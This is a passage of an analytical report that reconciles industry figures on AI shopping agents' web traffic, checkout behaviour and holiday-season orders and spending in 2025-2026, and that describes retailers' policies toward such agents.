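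HUMAN's data can thus produce a figure near Cheq's with a narrower definition and a favourable choice of days. Cheq hasn't said it made either choice, but neither would be dishonest.

Agent traffic to a single website can grow more than a hundredfold. Help Net Security reported that at the telecom carrier where Cequence identified agents by how fast their browsers updated, the new traffic grew from roughly 100 requests a day to between 19,000 and 32,000 within three weeks. That is a 190- to 320-fold increase, doubling every two and a half to three days. The agents signed in, reviewed bills and put devices in carts, and Cequence scored more than 270,000 of their transactions as automated but not malicious.

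The carrier's multiple is so high because Cequence counted only one new stream, starting the day after the stream launched. An agent may make 100 requests in a single errand, so the starting figure could represent a handful of customers. If the carrier had already been receiving 2,000 requests a day from older agents, and Cequence had counted those and the new stream together, the same surge would have been a rise of 10 to 16 times.

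Cases like this can also distort a figure for a whole network if a company averages its customers' growth multiples instead of adding up their traffic. If nine websites each go from 100 agent requests a day to 500, and a tenth goes from one to 1,000, the average of the ten multiples is 104.5, but total traffic has risen only about sixfold, from 901 requests to 5,500.

Traffic counts from different networks can differ even for the same shopping weekend. During Cyber Week 2025, Akamai saw agent traffic to American retailers spike on Black Friday, fall quickly and reach its lowest point on Cyber Monday. HUMAN's count for shops peaked on the Saturday, and Levine and colleagues described it as highly elevated throughout the sales. The two companies protect different shops, and people may use different agents to visit them. Cheq probably has a different mix of customers from either.

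A new detection rule could also explain part of the gap. Adding Muse raised DataDome's September count by 50%. On a network where older agents were rarer, the same addition would have raised the count by a larger percentage.

A small starting count seems the most likely main cause, because it doesn't require Cheq to have made a mistake and the carrier's traffic shows how strong the effect can be. If so, the hundredfold figure is compatible with HUMAN's and DataDome's, but it reflects how rare agents were on Cheq's network in August at least as much as how common they were by October.

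### The 80-fold rise of 2025

AI traffic has grown by large multiples from small bases before. HUMAN Security reported in *The 2026 State of AI Traffic & Cyberthreat Benchmark Report* (2026) that traffic from AI agents and agentic browsers grew 7,851% in 2025, or about 80-fold, but cautioned that 2024's volumes were very low. In December 2025, agents still made up only 1.7% of AI-driven traffic. Crawlers that collect training data made up 74%, and programs that fetch pages to answer people's questions made up 24%.

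Most of HUMAN's published figures are ratios, but *Examining AI Agent Traffic* (Edwards, 2025) reports that agents made nearly 4.5 million requests in August 2025, up 1,300% since January. January's total must therefore have been around 320,000, or about 10,000 a day, across all the customers in the count. A few thousand enthusiasts could have produced that much traffic. By comparison, HUMAN said at the time that it was verifying more than 20 trillion "digital interactions" a week.

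The growth in 2025 also followed product launches. ChatGPT Agent and Comet both came out in July, and total agent traffic more than tripled between July and September. It then more than doubled by November, for an average increase of 72.4% a month since July. Levine and colleagues called the pattern exponential. At that rate, traffic would have doubled every 39 days and grown more than 600-fold in the following year.

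Agent traffic has grown unevenly. Akamai found that agent activity fell in nearly every industry after Cyber Week 2025. HUMAN's count fell in May 2026, rose by 14.8% in June, fell again in July, and reached a new record in August, before Muse launched. Traffic seems to have grown in bursts when companies released or promoted a new agent, so a growth rate measured during a burst is a poor guide to the months after it.

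The leading agents have changed just as quickly. ChatGPT Agent made 88% of agent requests on HUMAN's network in July 2025 and about 16% that November, when Comet made 74%. Comet's share was down to 3.6% by October 2026, although its requests had fallen by only about 30% since August. Measuring Comet's traffic alone would have missed the surge.

HUMAN's 7,851% figure has since circulated widely, sometimes under other names. In July 2026, Fortune cited it, crediting HUMAN, as evidence that the surge was "massive everywhere you look". Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* attributed the same percentage to an analysis of Cloudflare data by a company called Decodo. It also reported 187% growth in AI-driven traffic, another of HUMAN's figures. Two networks are very unlikely to produce results that match to four digits, so Decodo probably took both figures from HUMAN rather than confirming them with data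 from a second network.

### Agents' share of all web traffic

The most quoted figures for automated traffic are of little use for measuring AI agent traffic. Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear wrote in Cloudflare's *Content Independence Day, one year on* that "agent traffic" had passed a historic threshold. They meant that bots of every kind, including search-engine crawlers and price scrapers, were now generating more traffic than people.

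DataDome's count of nearly 25 billion "AI agent" requests in the third quarter of 2026 is narrower, but most of those requests still came from crawlers. Two of Meta's crawlers made 12.4 billion of them, or about 135 million a day. Meta's agent, Muse, made 2.4 million a day in its first 12 days of full availability, so the two crawlers made about 55 times as many daily requests as the agent.

The surge would not have been visible in the broad total, which grew by 45% in the second quarter, to 17.7 billion requests, and by slightly less in the third, when agentic browser traffic multiplied. Akamai even saw agent activity fall around the end of 2025 while AI bot traffic grew by about 40%.

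HUMAN's chief executive, Stu Solomon, said in MediaPost's *Human Traffic Slows, Automation Grows 8 Times Faster* that of the online traffic the company observed, "about 2% came from agentic behavior". He was probably rounding up a figure from HUMAN's annual report, which attributes 1.7% of AI-driven traffic to agents. The 2% can't be a share of everything HUMAN sees. The company processed more than a quadrillion interactions in 2025, so 2% would be more than 20 trillion, but in December its researchers were still describing agent traffic as millions of requests a month.

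DataDome's numbers allow a rough upper limit on agents' share of all web requests. Agentic browsers made 0.7% of the AI requests it counted in September, assuming a third of the quarter's AI requests came that month. Digiday cites an estimate that automated systems of all kinds make 57.4% of web requests. If DataDome's customers are typical, and if every automated request they received came from AI, agents would have made 0.4% of all requests. At the daily rate of early October, the upper limit would be just under 1%.

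The true share is probably much lower, because many bots have nothing to do with AI. AI bots other than Google's main crawler made 4.2% of requests for web pages in 2025, according to Cloudflare (2025). Using that percentage instead puts agents at about 0.03% of all requests in September and 0.07% in early October. These are probably underestimates, because AI traffic has grown since 2025. They also combine measurements from two different networks.

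Retailers have published very little, but the online marketplace Etsy is an exception. Its chief executive, Kruti Goyal, said that traffic from agentic AI sources had grown 15-fold in a year from "a really tiny base", Digital Commerce 360 (2026) reported in April. It still made up less than 1% of Etsy's traffic at the end of June, according to a second article in Digital Commerce 360 (2026). Goyal seems to have included people who arrive through links in AI services, so the agents' own share would have been smaller. Both figures predate Muse. etailment's *KI-Shopping* (2026) pointed out that Adobe, which measures AI referrals across American retail sites, gives their growth but not their share of all visits.

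This evidence suggests that agents made less than 1% of web requests in early October 2026, and possibly less than 0.1%. If Cheq counts requests and its network is similar to the wider web, agents made less than about 0.01% of requests there when the 45 days began.

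## What AI agents do on shopping sites

AI agents mostly look at products. In October 2026, 85% of the agent requests that HUMAN Security counted went to product and search pages and only 1.9% went to checkout and payment pages, Search Engine Journal reported. Microsoft seemed to find far more buying, since a quarter of the agent sessions it analysed included a checkout. Much of the gap arises because HUMAN counted requests and Microsoft counted sessions.

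### Which pages agents request

HUMAN sorts requests by the page they reached, so a request to a checkout page doesn't show that anyone placed an order. The agent may have been checking the delivery charge, or the payment may have failed.

HUMAN Security's August report also counted reading articles as "product and search" activity. Media sites received more than a third of agent requests that month, so some of the browsing in this category is agents reading the news.

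Shops received about 60% of October's agent requests. If every checkout request went to a shop, checkout pages would have made up 3.2% of shops' agent traffic. The true share is probably lower, because travel sites, the second-largest group, also take payments.

The checkout share has changed little since 2025. The table combines HUMAN Security's monthly figures with figures from its *2026 State of AI Traffic and Cyberthreat Benchmark* (2026) and its post on the 2025 holiday sales.

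| Period | Product and search pages | Checkout and payment pages |
|---|---|---|
| All of 2025 | 77% | 2.3% |
| Black Friday to Cyber Monday 2025 | 83.3% | over 2% |
| August 2026 | 80% | 2.1% |
| September 2026 | 81% | 2.4% |
| October 2026 | 85% | 1.9% |

Checkout requests' share of all agent requests has dipped at times, and was below 1% in October 2025. But it was about the same before and after Muse's launch. Total agent requests grew eightfold between August and October, so checkout requests must have grown about sevenfold. They roughly doubled between September and October, even though their share fell.

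Digiday reported that HUMAN found a similar pattern in Muse's requests, 84% of which went to product and search pages. HUMAN also found that, in one sample, Muse was 25% more likely than other agents to reach checkout. If the other agents' rate was about 2%, Muse's was about 2.5%.

DataDome also sampled Muse's requests, and 8.9% reached what it calls sensitive pages, according to Pogorelec. Few of those requests clearly involved buying. Forms received 81% of them, about eight times as many as login pages, which leaves roughly 0.8% of all Muse's requests for payment, cart and account-creation pages together. Some of the forms may have been part of a checkout, while others could have been newsletter sign-ups or requests for a quote.

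Akamai classified traffic by type of request instead of by page. A GET request retrieves a page from a website, while a POST request triggers an action, such as logging a user in or adding an item to a cart. Over 30 days, online shops received 44.8% of the POST requests that AI bots sent to Akamai's customers, according to Help Net Security's *Somewhere in your traffic logs, a bot is doing more than looking*. When Help Net Security asked which actions the bots performed, Akamai did not say. The count also includes crawlers, and a POST request may only submit a search, so the figure is weak evidence of buying.

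### One errand counted three ways

If a customer asks an agent to find a good rucksack, the agent might compare 20 products in five shops, loading 20 pages in each, and buy one. Of the 100 pages, 98 would be search results, product descriptions, reviews and delivery terms. The other two would be checkout pages at the shop that makes the sale.

| Unit | Total | Number that include checkout | Share |
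|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 100 | 2 | 2% |
| Sessions | 5 | 1 | 20% |
| Errands | 1 | 1 | 100% |

The first two percentages are close to HUMAN's and Microsoft's, even though they come from the same errand.

Many shops show the full delivery charge only once there is something in the cart, so an agent comparing total prices at five shops might fill a cart at each, and might open a checkout page each time too. If it then bought from one shop, the other four would each record an abandoned cart. They might assume a customer had changed their mind, when the agent was only checking the price.

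Real errands are probably shorter. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and The Prompting Company, a startup that helps companies sell to agents, tested Muse, Instinct and two other agents in 11,307 runs. Andreessen Horowitz's *Welcome to the B2A Economy* reports that Muse almost always starts by taking up to 50 options from Meta's product catalogue. It sometimes also opens a browser, where it looks at three product pages on average.

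What HUMAN's 1.9% means depends heavily on how many requests an errand takes. If a checkout takes two requests, 1.9% means that nearly every errand reaches a checkout when the average errand takes 100 requests, but only about one in ten does when the average is ten. Andreessen Horowitz's result suggests that the second case is closer to the truth, at least for Muse. HUMAN doesn't appear to have published the number of requests per errand.

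### Visits that end in a purchase

Cequence, the security company that studied the telecom carrier's traffic, counts whole visits, so the number of pages an agent opens affects its figures less. It also records whether the agent took an action, defined as signing in, booking, buying, paying or managing an account. Infosecurity Magazine reported that the share of visits with an action rose from 1.4% to 13% among agents Cequence tracked from May to November 2026.

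Most of the ninefold rise in the share of visits with an action came from a fall in read-only visits. Visits with an action grew by 240%, while read-only visits fell by 73%. In May, 14 of every 1,000 visits included an action and 986 did not. Applying the two changes gives about 48 visits with an action and 266 without. That puts the share with an action at 15%, close to the published 13%. If the number of read-only visits had stayed the same, the share would have reached only 4.6%.

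These older agents therefore made about two-thirds fewer visits during months when HUMAN and DataDome saw agent traffic surge. Their users may have moved to newer agents for research. Muse, which Cequence counted separately as a new agent, took an action on 51% of its visits in its first 30 days. This is compatible with HUMAN's finding that 84% of Muse's requests are for browsing, because a visit with 19 product pages and one sign-in counts as a visit with an action, as does a visit to check on a parcel.

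Cequence's purchase figures are the most direct evidence here that agents buy things. Between 5 and 15 November, when shops were running early holiday deals, 3% of agent visits ended in a purchase, compared with 0.2% normally. The deals may explain part of this 15-fold rise, since people buy more when prices are low. Muse and five other new types of agent had also appeared since late September, and they could account for part of the rise if Cequence's normal rate comes mostly from the months before that.

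About 3% of agent visits during the early sales ended in a purchase. This may understate how often agents buy from shops, because Cequence protects companies in several industries, and an agent visiting a phone company may only be checking a bill.

### Why Microsoft found so many checkouts

Microsoft Clarity is a free tool that records how visitors use a website. On 29 October, Microsoft published an analysis of more than 5.2 million sessions involving agents, from 230,511 Clarity projects between 13 August and 9 September. Clarity recorded a checkout in 25.21% of those sessions and in 14.65% of sessions by people alone, according to *Checkout appears in 25% of AI agent sessions vs 15% for humans* (Rijo, 2026). The agents came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, so Muse was not among them.

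Counting sessions instead of requests can explain most of the gap between Microsoft's figure and HUMAN's, but not the gap between Microsoft's and Cequence's, because both of those companies count visits. Cequence found an action of any kind in only 13% of visits in November, about half the share in which Microsoft found a checkout.

One reason may be that Microsoft's agent sessions include actions by people. Many agents stop at a login, a card number or a final confirmation and return control to their user. In Fullstory's *A Tale of Three Agents*, for example, Anthropic's Claude Duet declined to type a password into a sign-up form and handed the form back. If an agent finds a pair of shoes and its user then pays for them in the same session, Clarity records a checkout in an agent session. Microsoft acknowledges that it can't currently separate the agent's actions from the user's.

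A tool that records every click might be able to tell some agents from their users. Fullstory found that Duet and Instinct click the exact centre of a button, and that Instinct holds each press a little longer. Muse would be harder to distinguish, because in this test its pointer curved and its clicks landed slightly off target, as a person's would.

Clarity may also record checkouts that never happened. It infers some events from button text and interaction patterns, and Microsoft's guide lists false positives among the method's limitations. A click on a button labeled "check out our new range" could conceivably count as a checkout.

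Rijo raises a more serious doubt about the number of sessions. The published percentages imply about 1.2 million agent sessions, less than a quarter of the 5.2 million in the headline. About 300,000 of those 1.2 million would have included a checkout. If the other 4 million sessions had none, the checkout rate for all agent sessions would be 5.8%.

Microsoft may have calculated the percentages only from sessions in which Clarity recorded at least one action, which would exclude visits where the agent just read. If it did the same for human sessions, 14.65% is too high for people as well. The comparison would then show that checkouts are more common among agent visits that include some action, but not how often an ordinary agent visit reaches checkout.

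Agents and people visited the same group of sites, but perhaps in different proportions, which could produce the same difference. If 30% of both agents' and people's visits to shops included a checkout, and visits to other sites never did, Microsoft's two percentages would follow if agents made 84% of their visits to shops and people made 49% of theirs. Agents would then be no more likely than people to reach the checkout of any given shop.

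In a survey described in PYMNTS's *The Agent Advantage*, no merchant that sells through its own site or app could consistently connect AI-driven visits to completed purchases. Thirty-seven percent could tell that a visit came from an AI platform but lost track of it before the purchase, and 12 percent couldn't tell agents from people at all.

### How stores treat agents

Some sites block agents before they reach a product page. HUMAN's customers blocked 21.9% of agent traffic in August, the highest rate the company had recorded. HUMAN attributed the increase to more customers enforcing policies on agents.

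On 21 October, Walmart announced Agent Profiles, which give each AI shopping agent its own profile in a customer's Walmart account. Customers can approve every purchase or let the agent spend up to a limit, such as $50, $100 or $200, and can delete the profile at any time. Walmart compared this to adding an authorised user to a credit card, according to The Straits Times' *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers*. CNA's *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers* added that agents don't receive card details and that Walmart can block those that break its rules.

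Walmart built an Agent Gateway that lets agents search and buy without clicking through its website. Muse began using it in late November, just before Black Friday. Etailment's *Walmart* (2026) reported that the gateway was still an invitation-only trial. An agent that shops at Walmart any other way needs a person's approval before each purchase.

Target's terms of 22 March treat anything its shopping agent buys, even by mistake, as "transactions authorized by you", Thubron reported in *Target puts customers on the hook for AI shopping assistant errors*. Target wrote the terms before the launch of the agent, which is based on Google's Gemini. Customers must review what the agent does and promptly report anything they didn't authorise, according to Wilkins in *Target Warns That If Its AI Shopping Agent Makes an Expensive Mistake*. They can still return unwanted goods under Target's usual policy.

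United Airlines banned outside agents on 11 November. Its terms require written permission for any fully or partly autonomous software that searches, books or buys on its website or app. Search Engine Journal's *United Requires Permission For AI Agents, Keeps Search Indexing Open* reported that the rule applies to browser extensions and to agents supervised by a person. Search engines may still index United's public pages. Travel Noire's *United Airlines Bans Unauthorized AI Agents From Booking Flights* reported that the ban extends to travel agencies and booking sites, and that United's contract with passengers allows it to cancel agents' bookings without notice.

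According to Infobae's *Amazon y Meta negocian levantar el bloqueo a Muse* (2026), Amazon has blocked Muse since 20 September, saying the agent entered its store without permission and doesn't identify itself. The article also reports that Amazon and Meta have since been negotiating over access.

Other retailers have chosen something in between. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* reports that the shopping channel QVC lets agents complete purchases, while Coach's owner, Tapestry, sells through Google's AI tools but keeps agents out of its own checkout.

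### Arguments for and against admitting agents

The main argument for admitting agents is that a shop that blocks them may lose the sale. A customer who wants a particular United flight will probably book it themselves if the agent fails, but one who asked for "a good rucksack" may never learn that a shop turned the agent away, because the agent will choose from other shops. Blocking is therefore riskier for a small shop selling widely available goods than for a company that customers seek out by name. If other agents open as few pages as Muse does, a shop has few chances to have its pages opened.

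Digiday noted that agents can also help people with disabilities who find ordinary shop pages difficult to use. None of the four experts it interviewed recommended blocking agents completely. Emily Pfeiffer, an analyst at Forrester, would ideally keep sites open and limit what bots can do on them.

Companies' most common public objection is security. United warned that customers who share their login details with an outside assistant could expose sensitive information, and that the assistant could make unintended purchases or spend their air miles. It also argued that an agent can't check a passenger in, because a person has to confirm that the bags contain no prohibited items. That is a reason to keep agents out of check-in, but it doesn't explain banning them from searching for fares.

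Cost may help explain United's ban on AI agents. Airlines pay for flight searches, the aviation analyst Henry Harteveldt told CBS News in *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers*, and United would want to avoid the expense of a surge in bot searches. An agent that makes dozens of searches for each booking costs an airline more than a customer who makes three. United has detected relatively few bookings by agents so far, so it isn't giving up much revenue. Harteveldt also said that blocking agents won't make United's fares easier to find.

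Retailers also want to protect their advertising revenue. Amazon earns $68.6 billion a year from advertising, nearly 10% of its revenue, and an agent that goes straight to a product may bypass the sponsored listings. United's chief executive, Scott Kirby, gave a related reason when he said he didn't want "to create another middleman". A company that deals only with an agent learns less about its customers and has fewer chances to sell them something else.

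Mark Bieschke, chief technology officer of the advertising agency RPA, told Digiday that a customer might call to complain about a legitimate purchase after forgetting that they had asked an agent to make it. Target's terms specify who pays in such a case, but someone still has to handle the complaint.

Walmart's gateway meets several of these objections, since Walmart knows which agent is buying, for whom and up to what amount. It also gives Walmart more influence over which products the agent chooses. Daniel Danker, a Walmart executive, said in March that when an outside agent queries Sparky, Walmart's assistant, Sparky selects and ranks the items to show. Walmart hasn't disclosed how it ranks products for agents or whether any results are paid placements, according to Search Engine Journal's *Your AI Shopping Assistant Chooses From What The Store Hands It*.

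The order in which products are listed can strongly affect what an agent buys. In an experiment described in the same article, nine AI models shopped from six shelves of products. They bought an obviously fake bargain 65% of the time when it came first and 34% of the time when it appeared elsewhere. The experiment did not include Muse or compare the models with human shoppers. Still, a customer whose agent sees only the list Walmart sends may have no easy way to notice a poor choice.

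### How blocking changes the figures

A low purchase rate among agents partly reflects whether shops let them check out. If half of all agent visits are to shops that block agents from checking out, and agents buy on 4% of their visits to other shops, their overall purchase rate is 2%. Some customers will complete the blocked purchases themselves, and the shop will then record an agent visit without a purchase, followed by a human sale.

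Poor site design can stop agents from shopping, just as a ban can. In a Gartner survey cited by Digiday, 61% of senior marketing leaders had adapted their content so that machines could interpret it, but only 30% had designed interfaces or workflows for transactions by agents. Microsoft has added a test to Clarity that simulates an agent's visit and shows whether the agent can check out, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Microsoft Clarity Gains Agentic Analytics & Ask Clarity*.

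Blocking also changes the number of requests. In the rucksack errand, the agent loaded 20 pages in each shop. A shop that blocked it immediately would have recorded one request. If HUMAN's 21.9% is a share of requests, and all agent visits followed this pattern, shops would have been blocking about 85% of visits. If blocked agents instead kept trying and sent 40 requests each, the same 21.9% would mean that shops blocked only 12% of visits. The published rate is therefore a poor guide to how many customers' agents were blocked.

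Tools that run inside a shop's pages, such as Clarity, may miss blocked visits entirely. If an agent is blocked before a page loads, its visit isn't counted as a session without a checkout, so blocking can make the remaining agents look more likely to buy.

An agent that buys through a gateway doesn't open the shop's checkout pages. If more shops build gateways, agents could place more orders while opening fewer checkout pages.

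Changes in blocking can also distort growth figures such as Cheq's. If a shop stops blocking agents and each agent visit goes from one request to 20, its agent requests will rise 20-fold with no additional customers. Some of Cheq's clients may have changed their blocking rules during the 45 days, which would have affected its total if Cheq counted requests.

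## Orders and payments during the 2026 holiday sales

Counts of purchases avoid some of the problems with counts of traffic, because an order counts once however many pages the agent opened first. Forter, which screens online orders for fraud, and the payments company Stripe both recorded very fast growth in purchases by AI agents in the autumn of 2026. But agents spent only about $20 million through Stripe's wallet over the Black Friday weekend, roughly $1 for every $2,000 that Americans spent online.

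### Forter's count of agentic orders

AI agents placed 197 times as many orders on Forter's network between 26 and 30 November as in the 2025 peak season, according to Forter's *Agentic BFCM 2026* (2026). Forter counts only orders the agent placed itself and excludes purchases by people who followed a link from ChatGPT.

Forter doesn't publish the number of orders. Shortly before, it had put orders from Thanksgiving to Sunday at only 115 times those in the same period of 2025, according to COINTURK's *AI alışveriş ajanları satışlarda yüzde 1 eşiğini aşamadı*. If agents placed equal numbers of orders on each day of the 2025 sales, Cyber Monday orders would have had to reach 525 times their 2025 level to raise the five-day figure to 197, which seems unlikely. Forter may have compared the two figures with different parts of the 2025 season, or begun to recognise more agents' orders in between.

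New clients could also have raised the count. Forter (2025) put its network at 400,000 businesses in December 2025, and Forter (2026) claimed nearly one million merchants the following June. But the value of all orders Forter approved over Cyber Week, from agents and people, rose only 19%, to $9.9 billion. If new clients brought in all of that increase and agents used them as much as the old ones, the count at old clients would still have grown about 166-fold.

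Much of the growth came before Muse. Forter recorded 16 times as many agentic orders in the last week of November as in the first week of September. Dividing the 197-fold increase since the 2025 holidays by 16 suggests that agents were already placing about 12 times as many orders in early September as during those holidays.

Forter first detected Muse in the week of 21 September, when agentic orders were 229% higher than a month earlier (about 3.3 times as high). HUMAN Security's count of agent requests roughly tripled between August and September. Forter's count may have missed Muse's first two weeks, as may DataDome's, which began the same week.

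By the last week of November, Muse was placing 53% of agentic orders on Forter's network. Grok, from the AI company xAI, placed 19%, ChatGPT 18% and Instinct 6%. Instinct's share is at least twice its share of HUMAN's October requests, which was at most 2.5%. Instinct may open fewer pages per purchase than other agents, or HUMAN may have missed some of its visits.

Perplexity's Comet and the Claude extension for Chrome are missing from Forter's list, though they accounted for about 7% of the agent requests HUMAN recorded in October. Both run on the customer's own computer. Forter may treat their orders as human ones, or their users may click "buy" themselves.

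The average agentic order during the sales was $218, compared with $98 for direct purchases. A few large orders push up the agents' average. From September to November it was $237, although 72% of the orders were for less than $200. If the 4% that cost more than $1,000 averaged $1,500 each, they would account for $60 of the $237. Travel orders averaged $509, but physical goods averaged $249, so travel can't explain the whole difference. People may save agents for purchases that take some research, or early users of agents may be richer than other shoppers.

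### Orders through stores' own pages

Cheq's traffic figure is easiest to compare with orders that agents placed on shops' websites, since orders placed through a commerce protocol may not load any pages. Forter doesn't publish a growth figure for website orders alone, but its other numbers allow an estimate.

In the week of 7 September, 15% of agentic orders went through stores' own pages and the rest through protocols. By the week of 23 November, 80% went through stores' own pages. The table sets the total for the first week of September to 100.

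| Agentic orders per week | Early September | Late November | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through stores' own pages | 15 | 1,280 | 85-fold |
| Through a commerce protocol | 85 | 320 | 3.8-fold |
| All | 100 | 1,600 | 16-fold |

Orders through stores' own pages therefore grew roughly 85-fold. This figure is approximate because the 16-fold growth is measured from the week of 1 September, while the 15% share is from the week after. If the share in the first week was 10%, orders grew 128-fold, and if it was 20%, they grew 64-fold.

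Forter's 80% also seems to count all of each agent's orders under a single method. It describes Muse, Grok, Instinct and ChatGPT Agent as using stores' pages, and their shares add up to exactly 80%. But Muse can also check out directly through connections to Shopify and Stripe. If it placed a quarter of its orders that way, growth in orders through stores' pages would fall to about 71-fold.

The 85-fold increase took about 12 weeks, compared with 45 days for Cheq's 100-fold increase. At a steady rate, 85-fold growth over 12 weeks is only about 11-fold growth over 45 days.

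Growth wasn't steady, though. Orders through stores' pages rose about 16-fold in three weeks, from 15 to about 245, if the 229% rise by late September started from about the level of early September and protocol orders had not yet changed. Steady growth from there to late November would have put them at about 30 times their starting level in mid-October, after 45 days. A count of HUMAN's requests limited to ChatGPT Agent and Muse also grew 30-fold between August and October. The order and request data therefore give similar growth for agents that use websites, at about a third of Cheq's figure.

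Without Muse, orders through stores' pages would still have grown about 29-fold over the 12 weeks, mostly because of Grok.

### Stripe's agent wallet

Instinct, Grok and Muse can pay with Stripe's Link wallet. Inc. Russia (2026) reported that agents' daily spending through Link in mid-November was nearly 80 times its level in early September. Ernie Tedeschi, Stripe's chief economist, calculated this from a seven-day moving average, which smooths out differences between weekdays and weekends.

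Spending had doubled in the last month of that period, so by mid-October it must already have been nearly 40 times its early-September level. Cheq probably measured nearly the same six weeks. A 40-fold rise in spending is well short of Cheq's 100-fold rise in traffic, but much closer to it than most of the traffic counts from Cheq's competitors.

Stripe also recorded a steeper rise in the number of purchases that agents made through Link, which grew 38-fold in the month before 29 September, according to Exame's *Compras feitas por agentes de IA crescem 38 vezes em um mês* (2026). At that rate, the increase would have exceeded 200-fold after another two weeks. Agent activity can therefore grow as fast as Cheq reported, at least for a few weeks and in a single wallet.

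A new wallet can grow this fast more easily than an established one. In September, Stripe announced that American customers could connect Link to Muse. The agent can then use a payment method saved in Link at more than a million businesses, and needs a single-use card only elsewhere. The early-September baseline covers about the last days before Muse's users could pay this way. Most of the growth after that may have come from people trying out a new product that worked only in the United States.

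Growth in shopping through AI agents appears to have slowed sharply after Muse's first weeks. Purchases had multiplied by 38 by the end of September, and by mid-October spending was only about 40 times its early-September level. The comparison is rough because the starting dates differ slightly and one figure counts purchases while the other measures spending. More than half of those who had bought something through an agent later did so again, so the early purchases weren't all one-off experiments.

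Flights, hotels and other travel made up more than 40% of spending in the latest week covered by the mid-November figures, while goods made up about a third.

On Black Friday, spending through the wallet was 95% higher than on the previous Friday, and the number of purchases was up 71%. iProUP's *Récord de compras con agentes de IA en Black Friday* (2026) also reported that the number of users rose by 49% and that a third of the day's buyers had never bought through an agent before. The day was a record, 36% above the previous peak set two days earlier.

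Eric Seufert, an analyst who writes Mobile Dev Memo, considered this weak for Black Friday, COINTURK reported. Adobe's estimate of all American online retail spending rose 3.4-fold between the same two Fridays, from $3.8 billion to $13.1 billion. Spending by agents less than doubled, so by that comparison their share of online spending fell on Black Friday.

Seufert's comparison is slightly unfair because Link's figures include travel, while Adobe's total covers only retail. On Black Friday, retail's share of agents' spending was twice its October average. If the share was at that average the previous Friday, agents' retail spending rose 3.9-fold, slightly more than Adobe's total. If the share had already risen by a third as the sales approached, agents' retail spending rose 2.9-fold. Agents' retail spending probably increased about as much on Black Friday as everyone else's.

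### The $20 million weekend

Stripe initially published only growth rates. *Who Used A.I. Agents to Shop Over Black Friday?* (2026), published by The New York Times on 1 December, gave an absolute figure. Its headline includes the answer "Hardly Anyone". According to ENTER.CO's *Compras con agentes de IA* (2026), the newspaper reported about $20 million in orders through Link between Black Friday and Cyber Monday. Stripe had processed $40 billion in payments over the same period of 2025.

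Adobe's figures give a similar proportion. Americans spent $13.1 billion online on Black Friday, $12.8 billion over the weekend and $15.6 billion on Cyber Monday, according to etailment's *US-Cyber-Week* (2026). The $20 million is about 0.05% of that total.

The Link figure is a minimum for spending by all agents, because Tedeschi has said that Link carries only a portion of Stripe's agentic transactions, and agents can also pay through other companies. Even if the total were ten times as large, it would be about 0.5% of online spending.

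The $20 million can also be used to estimate how little agents were spending before the surge. It averages $5 million a day over the four days. If Black Friday was an average day, agents spent about $2.6 million the previous Friday. Taking that as the mid-November level and dividing by 80 gives $32,000 a day in early September. At Forter's average of $237 an order, that is about 135 purchases a day in the whole United States. The estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two, but it shows that agent spending could grow 80-fold and still be very small.

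Instinct's own claims are hard to reconcile with these numbers. Shinn gave an annual rate of nearly $1 billion, or about $2.7 million a day. That would be as much as all agents together spent per day through Link in mid-November, by the same estimate. Yet Instinct places only 6% of agentic orders on Forter's network. Most of its purchases may bypass Link and the shops that use Forter, or Shinn may be counting more than completed purchases.

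At $218 an order, $20 million is about 92,000 purchases. Muse would have made about 49,000 of them if its share was the same as on Forter's network. Meta's October figures imply that Muse had 2.5 million daily users, so only about one in 200 would have bought something through Link on a typical day of the sales.

Brian Stempeck, co-founder of Evertune, which tracks how AI models describe brands, called agents' growth disappointing. Tedeschi agreed that agents were a small part of the business but said that customers seemed satisfied. Both views fit the data because Stempeck was judging the size of the market, while Tedeschi was judging the experience of people already in it.

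### Purchases after an AI referral

The best-known holiday figures for AI shopping concern AI referrals, where people do the buying themselves. Adobe found that these referrals to American retail sites were 91% higher on Cyber Monday than a year earlier, slightly above the 88% it had forecast. Search Engine Journal noted that growth had slowed from 670% the year before.

Growth also varied during the week. Marketplace reported early Adobe data showing referrals up more than 150% on Thanksgiving.

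On Cyber Monday, visitors referred by AI were 72% more likely than others to buy something, up from 17% a year earlier, and brought in 103% more revenue per visit, up from 35%. If revenue per visit from other visitors stayed the same, total revenue from AI referrals would have nearly tripled, although visits didn't quite double.

Shopify, whose software runs online shops, recorded faster growth. According to etailment (2026), AI-referred traffic to its merchants over the Black Friday weekend rose to 5.8 times the previous year's level, and orders from AI channels rose to 6.6 times. Orders per visit therefore rose by about 14%. Shopify counts sales worldwide, while Adobe covers only the United States. "AI channels" could also include some purchases completed inside an AI service.

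Shopify's president, Harley Finkelstein, told investors on 3 November that AI shopping agents were selling 3.3 times more than on the previous Black Friday, according to Digiday's *The case for and against brands blocking AI agents*. Forter's multiple is about 60 times larger. Finkelstein was probably using "agents" more broadly than Forter. He also said that the third quarter was the first in which Shopify saw people experimenting with personal agents that buy for them, so a count limited to those agents would have had almost nothing from 2025 to compare with.

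### Why conversion rates disagree

Quantum Metric, which analyses how people use websites, found that AI-referred visitors were less likely to buy than others. In the five days before Cyber Monday, 3.01% of their visits ended in a purchase, compared with 3.82% of all retail visits. This puts the purchase rate for AI-referred visits 21% lower, while Adobe's figure puts it 72% higher.

The difference in dates probably explains only part of the gap, because Adobe's AI referrals had also converted well when the sales weren't on. Digiday reported that in September they converted 90% better than other visits.

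The mix of shops could be more important, since people may well ask ChatGPT about furniture more often than about cosmetics. Suppose a cosmetics shop sells to 6% of its ordinary visitors and 7% of those who come from an AI service, while a furniture shop sells to 1% and 2%. If the cosmetics shop gets 60% of the two shops' ordinary visits but only 20% of their AI referrals, the overall rates are 4% for ordinary visits and 3% for AI referrals, even though AI referrals convert better at each shop.

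Some of Quantum Metric's AI visits could also have come from agents, which rarely buy. If people referred by AI convert 72% better than average and agents never buy, agents would have to make up more than half of those visits to bring the rate down to 3.01%. Such a large share makes mislabelled agents unlikely to be the whole explanation.

A higher conversion rate doesn't prove that AI persuades people to buy. Someone who has spent ten minutes discussing televisions with a chatbot may have been ready to buy one anyway. Adobe compares AI referrals with all other traffic combined, including people who idly clicked a link on social media. Search Engine Journal suggested that shops compare AI referrals with paid search and email separately. Adobe also sells a product that helps brands monitor how they appear in AI answers, so it benefits when AI referrals look valuable.

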